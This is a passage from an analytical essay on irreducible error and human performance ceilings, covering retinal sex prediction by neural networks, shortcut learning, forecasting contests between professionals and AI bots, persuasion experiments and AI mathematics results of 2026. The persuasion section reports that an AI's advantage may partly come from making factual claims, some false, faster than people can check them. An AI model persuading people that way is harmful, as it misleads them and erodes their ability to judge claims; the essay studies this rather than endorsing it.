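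Other groups have replicated the result for sex, usually with somewhat lower scores. In *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020) complained that Google had not shared its network, and trained their own on UK Biobank photographs. It was right 82.9% of the time. In *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021) used software that let doctors train a network without writing code, and reached 86.5% accuracy and an AUC of 0.93. The newest large replication is *The German National Cohort* by Roa, Beuse and colleagues (2026), a study of 48,460 adults in which standard networks were 84% accurate.

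In the studies that report AUC, the score depends strongly on the number of training photographs. The last two studies are from a group at the University of British Columbia: *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, 2023) and *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* (Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, 2025).

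| Study | Training photographs | AUC for sex |
|---|---|---|
| Poplin and colleagues | 1,779,020 | 0.97 |
| Korot and colleagues | 173,819 | 0.93 |
| Delavari and colleagues, 2023 | 3,306 | 0.66 and 0.73 on two test sets |
| Delavari and colleagues, 2025 | 2,071 | 0.72 and 0.75 for two networks |

A researcher with only a few thousand photographs could easily have concluded that the retina contains weak evidence of a person's sex. Accuracy also depends on the patients. Munk, Kurmann and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography*, had 135,667 photographs from a varied group of hospital patients, but predicted sex with an AUC of only 0.80. The AUC rose to 0.90 with three-dimensional scans of the retina, which contain more information than photographs.

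Korot and colleagues also tested their network on 714 photographs that specialists had rejected as too poor to assess, and it was still right on 77% of them. The specialists were judging whether they could see the main structures and small signs of disease, which turned out to be a poor guide to how much other information the photographs contained.

### Whether people can learn the cue

If people could quickly learn to tell male and female retinas apart, the earlier limit would have come from a lack of instruction rather than from their eyesight. One group in Japan looked for differences that a person could measure, including the angles of blood vessels, the colour of the retina and the shape of the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters*, a later paper from the same group, reports that combining these measurements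 gave an AUC of 0.78 in young adults. But the group had tested about 40 measurements on one set of 111 photographs, so some of the differences may have been due to chance.

Dieck and colleagues put a quiz online that began with a short tutorial on the angles between blood vessels, followed by 50 practice photographs with feedback and 50 test photographs without it. The 210 participants averaged 54%, and ophthalmologists did no better than anyone else. The best participants scored around 70%, but they may have been lucky rather than skilled. With only 50 test photographs, a person whose true accuracy is 54% will often score several points above or below that, and we would expect the luckiest of 210 such people to score a little over 70%.

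Delavari and colleagues had more success in their 2023 study. They first used their network to look for possible differences between male and female retinas. One technique marked the regions that most affected the network's output, and another altered photographs so that the network would classify them as more male or more female. The researchers listed 14 possible differences based on these images. Nine held up in 100 new photographs, and five of those held up again in another 400. Male retinas had longer blood vessels with more branches and junctions, more vessel coverage in one quarter of the retina, and a darker area around the optic disc.

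They then showed pairs of retinal photographs to 26 ophthalmologists and 31 other people and asked them to pick the man's retina in each pair. Before training, the ophthalmologists were right 51.6% of the time and the others 52.0%, no better than guessing. After about 15 minutes of instruction and practice, the two groups scored 65.9% and 66.2%.

This is better than the 54% in Dieck and colleagues' quiz, but part of the difference comes from the format. Comparing two photographs is easier than judging one, and 66% on pairs corresponds to about 61% on single photographs. The rest may be due to better teaching.

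Years of experience gave the ophthalmologists no advantage in identifying a patient's sex from the retina. They had seen thousands of retinas, but nobody had tested them on the patients' sex and told them when they were wrong. Delavari and colleagues compare this with an older study of people who identify the sex of day-old chicks, a job thought to require long experience. Once researchers identified and explained one useful feature, beginners quickly performed as well as professionals.

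Even after instruction, people did far worse than the best network. AUC is equivalent to the proportion of correct choices on pairs, so the trained ophthalmologists' 66% can be compared with the 97% that Poplin and colleagues reported, although the photographs differed. Converting both scores to d′ gives the ophthalmologists an efficiency of about 5% relative to that network. An ideal observer would do at least as well as the network, so if the two sets of photographs are equally informative, the ophthalmologists' true efficiency was at most about 5%.

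Delavari and colleagues' own network had an AUC of only 0.73 on similar photographs, so the ophthalmologists who learned from it came fairly close to its performance. A better network might have suggested more features to teach. We therefore do not know how much of the remaining gap comes from human vision and how much from teaching only a few of the useful differences.

### Whether the networks used shortcuts

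A network can get the right answer by relying on something that happens to go along with it in a particular dataset, which researchers call a *shortcut*. If one clinic treated mostly women and used a different camera, a network could learn to predict sex by recognising the camera. Dieck and colleagues mention a half-serious suggestion from fellow ophthalmologists that Google's network had detected traces of mascara.

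Researchers have tried to rule out several kinds of shortcut:

- **Disease.** Some eye diseases are more common in one sex. Delavari and colleagues excluded all diseased eyes from their 2023 study, and the network still did better than chance.
- **Age and health.** In 2025 they used patients with diabetic eye disease, choosing men and women who were similar in age, ethnicity, severity of disease and blood sugar. Their networks still reached an AUC of 0.72 to 0.75.
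- **A particular camera or clinic.** Korot and colleagues tested their network on 252 patients from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, photographed with a different camera. Accuracy fell from 86.5% to 78.6%. It was 85.4% for patients whose fovea, the centre of sharp vision, was healthy, and 69.4% for the rest.

The Moorfields results are the hardest to explain by a shortcut. Damage to the fovea should not make mascara or a camera harder to detect, but it would hide anatomical differences near the centre of the retina. Dieck and colleagues found further evidence against a shortcut by covering parts of 120 photographs with a grey square. In 80% of the photographs, the network's answer depended strongly on the area around the optic disc.

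Some other tests are weaker evidence than they seem. In one patient from Korot and colleagues' study, the recorded sex differed from the genetic sex, and the network predicted the genetic sex. But the network was wrong about roughly one patient in seven, so this could easily have been an ordinary mistake. Dieck and colleagues tested 36 photographs of people with Turner syndrome, who have a single X chromosome, and the network classed 33 of them as female. This is evidence against the theory that the network was detecting a pattern found only in people with two X chromosomes, but not against the theory that it was detecting mascara, which women with Turner syndrome can wear too.

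Poplin and colleagues' two test groups were an incomplete check because the training photographs came from the same two sources. The later studies show that men's and women's retinas differ, and the five differences that Delavari and colleagues confirmed are anatomical, but nobody has shown how much of the AUC of 0.97 comes from anatomy.

Whether a shortcut matters depends on the question. A trace of mascara is legitimate information for telling a patient's sex from the photograph, so it raises the ceiling for that task, but not for telling sex from the retina alone.

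Shortcuts are a more serious problem when networks diagnose disease, because a network may partly be estimating the patient's age. *Shortcut or Overlap?* (Sharma, 2026) tested for this in six networks that process retinal photographs or chest X-rays. It removed information about age and sex from each network's internal description of each image, trained a new disease classifier on what was left, and measured how much accuracy fell. Accuracy could fall because the classifier had been using age as a shortcut, or because the disease changes the image in the same way as ageing does, so that removing information about age also removes some information about the disease.

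To distinguish them, Sharma paired each ill patient with a healthy one of similar age and the same sex, then repeated the procedure. In these pairs, age and sex no longer help to predict who is ill, so any remaining fall in accuracy must have come from removing genuine signs of disease. Removing age and sex had reduced accuracy in all 12 comparisons among unmatched patients. After matching, no comparison showed a detectable reduction. One set of glaucoma patients was too small to match on sex as well as age, but matching on age alone was enough.

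Part of the networks' apparent skill had therefore come from recognising which patients were older or male. The rest was genuine, as the classifiers still had AUCs of 0.72 to 0.80 among the glaucoma patients matched on age. Without this kind of check, a comparison between networks and doctors could exaggerate the networks' skill.

### Why agreement between raters is not a ceiling

When no independent answer exists, researchers often ask several people to label each case. A small example shows that a program can do better than the rate at which these people agree with one another, though many researchers assume it cannot.

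Suppose two doctors each give the right yes-or-no diagnosis in 80% of cases, and their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right (0.8 × 0.8 = 64%) or both are wrong (0.2 × 0.2 = 4%), for a total of 68%. A program that is always right agrees with each doctor 80% of the time, which is more often than the doctors agree with each other.

In *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) also found in a large set of simulations that programs could exceed the agreement between people, especially when the people's labels contained many random errors. The paper cites earlier work that found many real programs doing so.

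Agreement can mislead in the other direction too. If both doctors learned the same mistaken rule, they might be wrong about the same 20% of cases and agree on everything. A perfect program would then match their labels only 80% of the time and look worse than either doctor.

Taking a majority vote reduces random errors but doesn't eliminate them. With three independent doctors who are each right 80% of the time, the majority is right in 89.6% of cases, so a perfect program scored against the majority would appear to be wrong in about 10% of cases. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) notes that researchers can observe how often people agree but not how often they are right, and shows how to estimate accuracy from agreement under certain assumptions. In the example with two doctors, who agree in 68% of cases, p² + (1 − p)² = 0.68, where p is each doctor's accuracy, which gives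 p = 0.8. The calculation fails if the doctors share mistakes, and the labels alone may not reveal whether they do.

### Estimating irreducible error from probabilities

*Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (2022) proposes calculating irreducible error directly from its definition, using probabilities instead of yes-or-no labels. If the true probabilities of "yes" for four patients are 0.9, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.5, the estimate is (0.1 + 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.5)/4 = 30%. The method does not require building a good program first.

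Random errors in the raters' probabilities can make the estimate of irreducible error too low. If the true probability of "yes" is 0.6, the irreducible error is 0.4. But if half of the raters say 0.4 and the other half say 0.8, the less likely answers have probabilities of 0.4 and 0.2, which average only 0.3. Knowing that "yes" is the more likely answer solves the problem, because we can then average the probabilities of "no", 0.6 and 0.2, to get 0.4.

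Raters who are too cautious cause the opposite error. If doctors say 70% when they are right 95% of the time, the estimated error for those cases would be 30% instead of 5%. Ushio and colleagues correct for this by calibrating the stated probabilities, which means adjusting them to match actual outcomes.

Well-calibrated raters can still overestimate the irreducible error if they miss information in the data. In 2015, an ophthalmologist who gave every retinal photograph a 50% chance of coming from a male patient would have been almost perfectly calibrated, and the irreducible error estimated from those answers would have been 50%. Korot and colleagues' network later got the patient's sex wrong only 13.5% of the time. The 50% estimate would have reflected what ophthalmologists could see, but it was far too high as a limit on what could be predicted from the photographs.

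A working program, such as KataGo in Go, shows only that irreducible error is no higher than the program's own error rate, within the uncertainty of the test.

### Ranking the evidence

The kinds of evidence below are ordered only roughly from strongest to weakest, because a careful physical measurement can be stronger evidence than a proof with unrealistic assumptions.

1. **Proof.** A proved limit applies to every performer, including machines that nobody has built yet. It can fail in practice because the real task does not meet the assumptions. Shannon's formula, for example, assumes a particular kind of noise. People may also mistake the best current method for the proved limit. An ideal-observer calculation is a proof of this kind, and is only as good as its description of the images.
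2. **Exhaustive solution.** Chess endgame tables give the correct result for every position they cover. A programming error could corrupt them, and a change in the rules, such as a limit on the number of moves, can change the answer. They also cannot show how well people play in positions too large to solve.
3. **Independent physical standard.** Experimental structures let the organisers of CASP check predictions without relying on the predictors' opinions. Near the ceiling, though, errors in the experiment can be as large as errors in the prediction. The standard may also leave out much of what people care about.
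4. **Convergence of different methods.** If methods that work in different ways stop at the same score, the task itself may be stopping them. They may instead share the same data or mistaken labels. Roa and colleagues found that several types of network performed similarly at predicting sex, but all of them had learned from the same collection of photographs.
5. **A plateau of one method.** This usually reveals more about the method than the task. Algebraic codes stalled well short of the Shannon limit, and networks trained on a few thousand retinal photographs scored far below those trained on more than a million. A plateau is better evidence if many people have tried hard to end it with new methods and more data.
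6. **Expert impression.** A whole profession can miss the same errors and signals. The best draughts players at least had strong opponents to expose their mistakes, but ophthalmologists had no feedback at all on recognising a patient's sex.

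## Forecasting and persuasion, where people are said to be near the limit

Expert impressions of a ceiling, the weakest kind of evidence on that list, still appear in arguments about AI. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. Researchers have since run large contests and experiments relevant to both predictions.

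### Why success at games may not carry over

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that machines far outperform people at chess, and that a person working with a chess program can hardly do better than follow its advice. They attribute this to chess rewarding fast sequential calculation, which they think few real tasks do. Where a task does need superhuman speed, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, people build narrow automatic tools for the fast parts and keep control of the whole. They also think it makes little sense to judge human ability without tools, which have always been part of it.

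The other half of the argument is about irreducible error. A chess position contains all the information needed to find the best move, so more calculation can improve play until it is perfect. An election six months away depends partly on scandals, illnesses and decisions that have not happened yet, and more calculation cannot supply that missing information. If good forecasters already use most of what anyone can know, a far more intelligent forecaster would score only slightly better. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that many important tasks are like this, and that human performance on them is "essentially near that limit".

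The prediction compares AI only with trained people, particularly teams, who may use simple automated tools. On persuasion, it covers only getting people to act against their own interest, which is much harder than changing their opinions. Narayanan and Kapoor say they are unsure how much to allow for minor human weaknesses, such as forecasters stating poorly calibrated probabilities or persuaders running out of patience. If a machine won only by avoiding such weaknesses, both sides could say the result supported their view.

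Narayanan and Kapoor also did not quantify "meaningfully," so a small but reliable lead for AI would not clearly refute the prediction. They did not estimate the irreducible error in either task.

### The reply that champions keep losing their place

The AI Futures Project, a group of researchers who expect very fast AI progress, accepts in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that irreducible error exists but sees no reason to place it at the human level. They argue that people have repeatedly mistaken the best current forecasters for the best possible ones. In 1980, they suggest, Narayanan and Kapoor would have named professional pundits as the limit. The psychologist Philip Tetlock later identified "superforecasters", a small group who did better than the previous best. By 2010 Narayanan and Kapoor would have named a single superforecaster, and by 2020 a team of them working without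 software. Their actual standard, a team with simple tools, is the latest in this series.

The group adds that evolution never selected people for estimating probabilities accurately, so it would be a strange coincidence if they had reached the maximum. Larger populations also produce better champions. If a skill follows a bell curve, the best of 100 people will typically be about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, the best of a million about 4.9, and the best of eight billion about 6.4. Each tenfold increase in population adds less than the one before. The AI Futures Project thinks that talent has a longer tail than a bell curve, which would make the later gains larger.

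These arguments show that the best performance so far is a poor guide to the best possible, but they don't show how much room is left. Sprinters also kept lowering the 100 metres record, yet Einmahl and He's cautious estimate of the limit leaves men only about a tenth of a second to gain. The argument from evolution has a similar weakness, because people can reach the ceiling of an easy task that evolution never prepared them for, as children do when they learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly.

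The AI Futures Project partly agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor. It thinks there is "probably some room to improve in forecasting", but perhaps not very much, and agrees that they chose their example well. The two sides therefore disagree less about forecasting than a reader would expect from their titles. The group does not concede the point about persuasion, and asks whether someone who had seen only their native village could have predicted a speaker as charismatic as Steve Jobs or Ronald Reagan.

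### Separating avoidable error from bad luck

Forecasters usually measure accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Suppose that an event has a true chance of 0.7. A forecast of 0.7 will score (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it does not, so on average it will score

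0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21.

A forecast of 0.6 will average 0.7 × 0.16 + 0.3 × 0.36 = 0.22. In general, if q is the true chance and p the forecast,

average Brier score = q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

No forecaster can reduce the term q(1 − q), which is 0.21 here, but a better one could avoid the term (p − q)², which is 0.01.

The forecaster who says 0.6 misses a quarter of the possible improvement over knowing nothing, even though a gap of 0.01 looks trivial next to a score of 0.21. Someone who knew nothing and always said 50% would score 0.25, so a perfect forecaster would improve on that by only 0.04. The gap is also worth money. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay, for example, £1 if an event happens, and the price serves as a probability. Someone who believed the probability was 0.6 would sell a contract worth 70 pence on average for 60 pence, giving the buyer an expected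 profit of 17%.

Luck easily hides a gap of this size. The worse forecast gets the better score whenever the event does not happen, which is 30% of the time. In a contest with 50 such questions, the worse forecaster would often win, and it would take about 340 independent questions for the expected gap to reach twice its standard error.

As with a medical diagnosis, the "true chance" depends on the information available. Suppose 0.7 is the best estimate from public information, and a private poll would move it to 0.9 or 0.5 with equal probability. The best possible average score is 0.21 without the poll and (0.09 + 0.25)/2 = 0.17 with it.

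*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compares market prices on 3,175 questions from prediction platforms with prices for the same questions ten days later. The average Brier score fell from 0.0843 to 0.0767, so ten days of news and trading removed about 9% of the error. The limit of forecasting therefore depends on the information available, just as the limit on weather forecasts depends on the instruments, and a claim that people are near it is incomplete unless it specifies that information and the date of the forecast.

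Human forecasters also have limited time to read. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, describes the company's program reading Ethiopian election results in Amharic and following Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travels. He writes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that such a program can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. Those documents were public, so a person could in principle have used them. If the limit is what can be learned from everything public, people fall short of it partly because they read slowly. Speed may therefore matter more in forecasting than Narayanan and Kapoor assumed, unless the extra reading adds little.

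### How predictable world events are

Nobody knows the true chance of an election result, so researchers can only estimate the irreducible error indirectly. Scott Alexander discusses one such estimate in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*. It comes from a 2010 study, co-authored by Daniel Reeves, in which the typical error of prediction markets was only about 3% smaller than that of simple statistical models for American football games and 6% smaller for cinema takings. If people betting money barely improve on a formula, perhaps little of the remaining error can be removed.

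Alexander, who also helped write the AI Futures Project's reply, objects that sports leagues try to keep games unpredictable so that people will watch, using salary caps and player drafts to keep teams evenly matched. Reeves and his co-authors had anticipated this objection and repeated the analysis on games between a team with a winning record and one with a losing record. The markets' advantage was still small.

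Geopolitical questions seem to be more predictable than sport. A constant forecast of 50% has a Brier score of 0.25. Markets improved on that by about 0.04 on the sports questions, while professional forecasters on the forecasting site Metaculus improve on it by about 0.13, to around 0.12. Apart from chance variation, the irreducible error on the Metaculus questions can be no higher than the professionals' score, but how much lower it is remains unknown.

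Alexander uses three analogies to guess how much better the best possible AI could forecast than the best people. In the first, he supposes that the AI will improve on them by as much as prediction markets improved on simple models. The second uses the lead of an elite forecasting team called Samotsvety over ordinary superforecasters, and the third uses the handicap, measured in pawns, that chess programs can now give grandmasters. For events that a market rates at 50% and that do happen, he estimates that the AI would on average have given a probability of 54%, 56% or 62%, depending on the analogy.

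An average of 54% could come from a forecaster that is much more useful than a coin toss. Suppose the AI forecasts 64% for half of these questions and 36% for the rest, and is perfectly calibrated. Among the events that happen, 64% will have received the higher forecast, so their average forecast is 0.64 × 64% + 0.36 × 36% ≈ 54%. The AI's Brier score would be about 0.23, compared with the market's 0.25. The most generous analogy corresponds to forecasts of about 75% and 25%, with a score of 0.19.

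Each analogy holds only if forecasting has about as much headroom as whatever it is compared to, which is the point in dispute. Alexander also warns that some of the conversions are rough guesses. He gives about a 70% chance that AI will far surpass the best people and a 30% chance that it will level off at or slightly above them.

### Metaculus professionals against bots

Metaculus regularly compares a team of its professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs, or bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bot team's average score per question against the professionals. A score of zero is a tie, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

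| Season | Bot team's score | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The summer result, published on 1 December 2026, is almost exactly a tie. If the two teams were equally good, luck alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. This doesn't prove that they are equal, because that probability implies a margin of error of roughly six points in either direction. The bots could be several points behind or ahead, though the result makes a deficit as large as those of early 2025 very unlikely.

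Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. Adding more bots to the team did not help, since a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

The comparison between people and machines is also blurred because top human forecasters, according to de Neufville, already use AI to find information and supplement their analysis. Narayanan and Kapoor allow their human team simple automated tools, but a modern language model is not a simple tool. If the professionals used one, the tie understates how well bots would do against the team in Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction.

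The Metaculus Cup, an open tournament with about 50 questions a season, is less controlled. People took the top two places in spring 2026, and Preseen's bot came third. On 20 August, a bot called laertes led the unfinished summer tournament, and bots held five of the top ten places. Forecasters on Metaculus had given a bot a 15% chance of winning it.

In July, before most of these results, Alexander (2026) reviewed the evidence in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. He thought the best bots and the best people were "too close to clearly tell apart", with the bots perhaps slightly better in finance and people slightly better elsewhere. The summer comparison of teams is consistent with his view.

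Alexander had also heard from a company founder whose program had turned $35 into $2 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months. Even if the figures are right, profits like these are poor evidence of better judgement. A program can check hundreds of markets a week for obvious mistakes, while a person may need hours for each one. The founder told Alexander that the program had already taken the easy money and could not repeat the result. Founders whose programs lost money also have less reason to report their results.

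### ForecastBench and copied prices

A second comparison comes from ForecastBench, which tests AI systems on two kinds of question. Dataset questions are about series of numbers such as share prices and economic statistics. Market questions come from prediction platforms and more often require judgement about single events. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which no AI system had done before.

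The superforecasters made their predictions in July 2024. The institute compares them with newer AI systems by adjusting for question difficulty, and acknowledges that the comparison becomes less reliable with time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters in that test worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection matters here because Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is mainly about teams. ForecastBench combines the individual forecasts by taking their median, which gives one of the advantages of a team without the discussion. Good Judgment also pointed out that Metaculus professionals had led the bots "by a large margin". That was fair for results up to mid-2025, but out of date by September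 2026, when Metaculus published its spring analysis, Wilson's *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*.

A more serious problem is that forecasters on ForecastBench can see a market price for each market question. Good Judgment notes that GPT-4.5's answers had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it received. A model that just repeated the price would look nearly as good as the human crowd that set it, while adding no information.

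Dominus examined 527 sets of forecasts and found that 442 were significantly less accurate than the market. None was clearly more accurate after correcting for the number of tests. Without the market price, ForecastBench's own baseline models scored 51.5 on a 100-point index where always answering 50% scores 50. With the price they scored 68.1, but they would have scored 70.9 by submitting it unchanged, so on average their changes to the price made it less accurate.

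The two exceptions were Cassi's system and the superforecasters, whose Brier scores were 0.022 and 0.017 better than the market's. Dominus tested these two separately because other people had already singled them out, and in that test both leads were unlikely to be luck. On the 57 settled market questions, the superforecasters scored 0.083, about 17% better than the 0.100 scored by market prices on the day the forecasts were due, although the benchmark had given them only prices from ten days earlier. Market prices were therefore probably some way from the ceiling in 2024.

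The Financial Times compared an AI system with both markets and superforecasters on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions from November 2024 onwards. In Good Judgment's account, the AI did as well as the market and the superforecasters did better. Before the September 2025 decision, the superforecasters put the chance of a cut at 100%, the market was in the low 90s and the AI was at one point below 90%. The cut happened, so the superforecasters were right to be more confident, but a forecast of 92% would have scored only 0.0064 Brier points worse. With such a small difference on that decision and only eight scheduled decisions a year, the comparison is too limited to establish a general advantage.

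### Experiments on persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the largest direct comparison of AI with skilled human persuaders. It covers 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, in four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026. Earlier work had suggested that AI could match or beat ordinary online workers, but an older AI system had failed to match the professional debaters it faced.

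In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated it again. They were not told which kind of partner they had. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes.

The human persuaders had strong incentives and, in some cases, long preparation. All the debaters had reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, were paid for about eight hours of research and could win up to £1,000. The canvassers were professionals from a British fundraising firm who had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

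| Human persuaders | Average shift they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

During the eight hours of coaching, debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them, see how much each of their earlier conversations had persuaded the other person, and read what the AI would have said at any point. Afterwards they made about 54% more factual claims per conversation, but their improvement in persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance. Across the first two experiments, no individual person's estimated effect was as large as the AI's average.

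Hackenburg and colleagues then made the AI write messages of roughly human length at roughly human speed. It normally replied in less than a second with about 294 words, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. Under these limits, its estimated lead over the coached debaters fell to zero, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points.

Typing speed is a limit of the humans rather than the task, so at least for changing opinions by text, the result conflicts with Narayanan and Kapoor's view that speed is irrelevant to most tasks outside games. But it also suggests that the AI had no large advantage in choosing what to say. The experimenters disabled copy and paste, so the debaters could not use prepared paragraphs. A human team with a searchable library of good replies, which is a simple automated tool, might have closed much of the gap, but the experimenters did not test this.

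The tie at human speed does not establish a ceiling for messages of that length. The debaters and the AI are very different performers, but they were using similar strategies. The debaters had just trained on this AI's methods, and the experimenters had told the AI to persuade mainly by providing information. A different strategy might have worked better.

The number of factual claims in a conversation was a good predictor of how persuasive it was, and a better one than the number of accurate claims. Slowing the AI reduced its claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Participants were poor at spotting false claims. Some of the AI's advantage may therefore come from making claims faster than people can check them, which would raise the ceiling for a persuader who does not care about accuracy.

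When Hackenburg and colleagues questioned participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4 and was no longer detectable.

### Whether people acted against their own interest

People lose nothing by changing their opinions about policy, so those three experiments do not test Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuasion. The fourth came closer because it involved money. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers, whose firm had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with the control group, people who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more on average, and people who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more.

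This was a large difference in behaviour, but the donors probably did not act against their interest. Narayanan and Kapoor had discussed an earlier test in which an AI tried to persuade people to give a £20 bonus to charity. They argued that people often donate willingly, so such a test provides little evidence about whether AI could talk someone into doing something dangerous. That objection is stronger for £1. The donors may have been glad to learn what their money could do, and Hackenburg and colleagues themselves describe the stakes as low. When participants received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

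A closer test would remove the good cause. Experimenters could offer people a choice between two payments, have a persuader argue for the smaller one, and refund the difference afterwards. Raising the difference from £1 to £20 and then £200 would show whether AI kept its lead as the cost became harder to ignore. The human persuaders would need relevant practice. Hackenburg and colleagues mention experienced salespeople and negotiators as groups that might do better than the persuaders they tested.

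Forecasting's irreducible error can be written as a formula, although nobody knows the true probabilities needed to calculate it. There is no equivalent formula for persuasion. Some people will refuse to hand over £200 whatever anyone tells them, but no experiment has measured how many would refuse the best possible persuader. If people and AI both had low success rates, that would fit Narayanan and Kapoor's view, but better persuaders might still succeed.

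### What would count for each side

A tie between people and bots in 2026 is weak evidence about the ceiling, because improving bots would reach the human level whether or not they then stopped improving. Professionals clearly won three of the four Metaculus contests in 2024 and 2025, and both contests in 2026 were close. The change from −1.25 in the spring to −0.26 in the summer is far too small to show whether the bots are still catching up or have started to level off.

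It would support Narayanan and Kapoor if bots stayed level with the professionals for several years while AI kept improving at other tasks. Alexander expects the opposite but accepts this test. He thinks levelling off would suggest "something special about the human level", and that there should be a decisive answer within two years. Two years may be too short if the gap is small. Pooling six contests as large as the one in summer 2026 would reduce the margin of error from about six points to about two and a half.

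Levelling off could also occur because bots that rely on market prices and published human forecasts would tend to stall near the accuracy of the people who produced them, even if the ceiling were far away. To rule this out, organisers could hide all human forecasts from some of the bots and check whether they stall at the same level. They could also give people and bots more information and time. If neither improved with extra research, but both improved as the event drew nearer, missing information would be the likely limit.

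De Neufville also cites the bots' obvious faults as a sign that they are not close to their ceiling. They cannot always open web pages that people can read, and they sometimes handle probabilities badly. These faults are good evidence that bots will improve, but weaker evidence about how far the best people are from the limit, since people can already read those pages.

The AI Futures Project would be clearly right only if bots repeatedly beat a live team of professionals over many hundreds of questions, with the team free to discuss and update its forecasts. To address the caveat about calibration, organisers could fit a correction to the professionals' past forecasts and apply it automatically to their new ones. If the bots still won, their forecasts must have used information or inferences about the events that the people had missed.

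The size of any lead bots gained over professionals would matter as much as its existence. If bots settled at a Brier score of 0.115 on questions where professionals score 0.12, the AI Futures Project would be right that the limit is not exactly at the human level, and Narayanan and Kapoor would be right that people were close to it. A score of 0.08 would mean that at least a third of the professionals' error had been avoidable, so it would be hard to describe them as near the limit.

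## Using judgements of headroom to forecast superhuman capability

A good forecast can still turn out wrong, so judging forecasters takes hundreds of questions. Mathematicians can learn more from a single answer, because a trained reader or a suitable program can check a proof that neither could have found. But they do not know how far the best mathematicians are from the best possible performance on the questions they care about. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) recall that no algorithm can decide, for every equation in whole numbers, whether it has a whole-number solution. This result, known since 1970, means that no program will answer every mathematical question, but it does not show that distance.

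### The mathematics results of 2026

One practical measure is how many problems from a fixed list are solved in a given time. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them, and found that 32 of the top 100 were solved in the six months before December 2026, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were solved from 1992 to 2025. It is equivalent to 64 a year, 16 times the previous single-year record of four.

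A ranking by mentions may favour problems that stayed open for a long time, since they had more years to collect mentions. This could make past progress look slower than it was, but hardly by a factor of 16. Koucký and Rozhoň's *TCS500 benchmark* instead lists problems in theoretical computer science that were open on 1 January 2026, and gives the probability that each now has a public solution. Such a list is good for tracking progress from now on but offers no comparison with earlier decades.

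The largest batch of results came on 6 October, when OpenAI published 722 papers on 372 problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* credits them to an unreleased internal model. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. For 42% of them, it supplied a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. By 10 October, it had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others.

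OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it fully solved roughly 6% of them. Each result took about as much computing as three hours of OpenAI's most expensive chatbot subscription. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that this computing cost $100 to $1,000 per result. A few results, including the most famous one, did not come from this standard procedure and probably cost far more.

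That result concerned the Riemann hypothesis, then arguably the best-known open problem in mathematics. The hypothesis states that all the nontrivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which determines how regularly prime numbers are spaced, have a real part of exactly ½. OpenAI's model proved that none has a real part above 7/8. Nobody had previously ruled out zeros in a strip of any fixed width. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the full hypothesis with internal versions of the company's model Claude.

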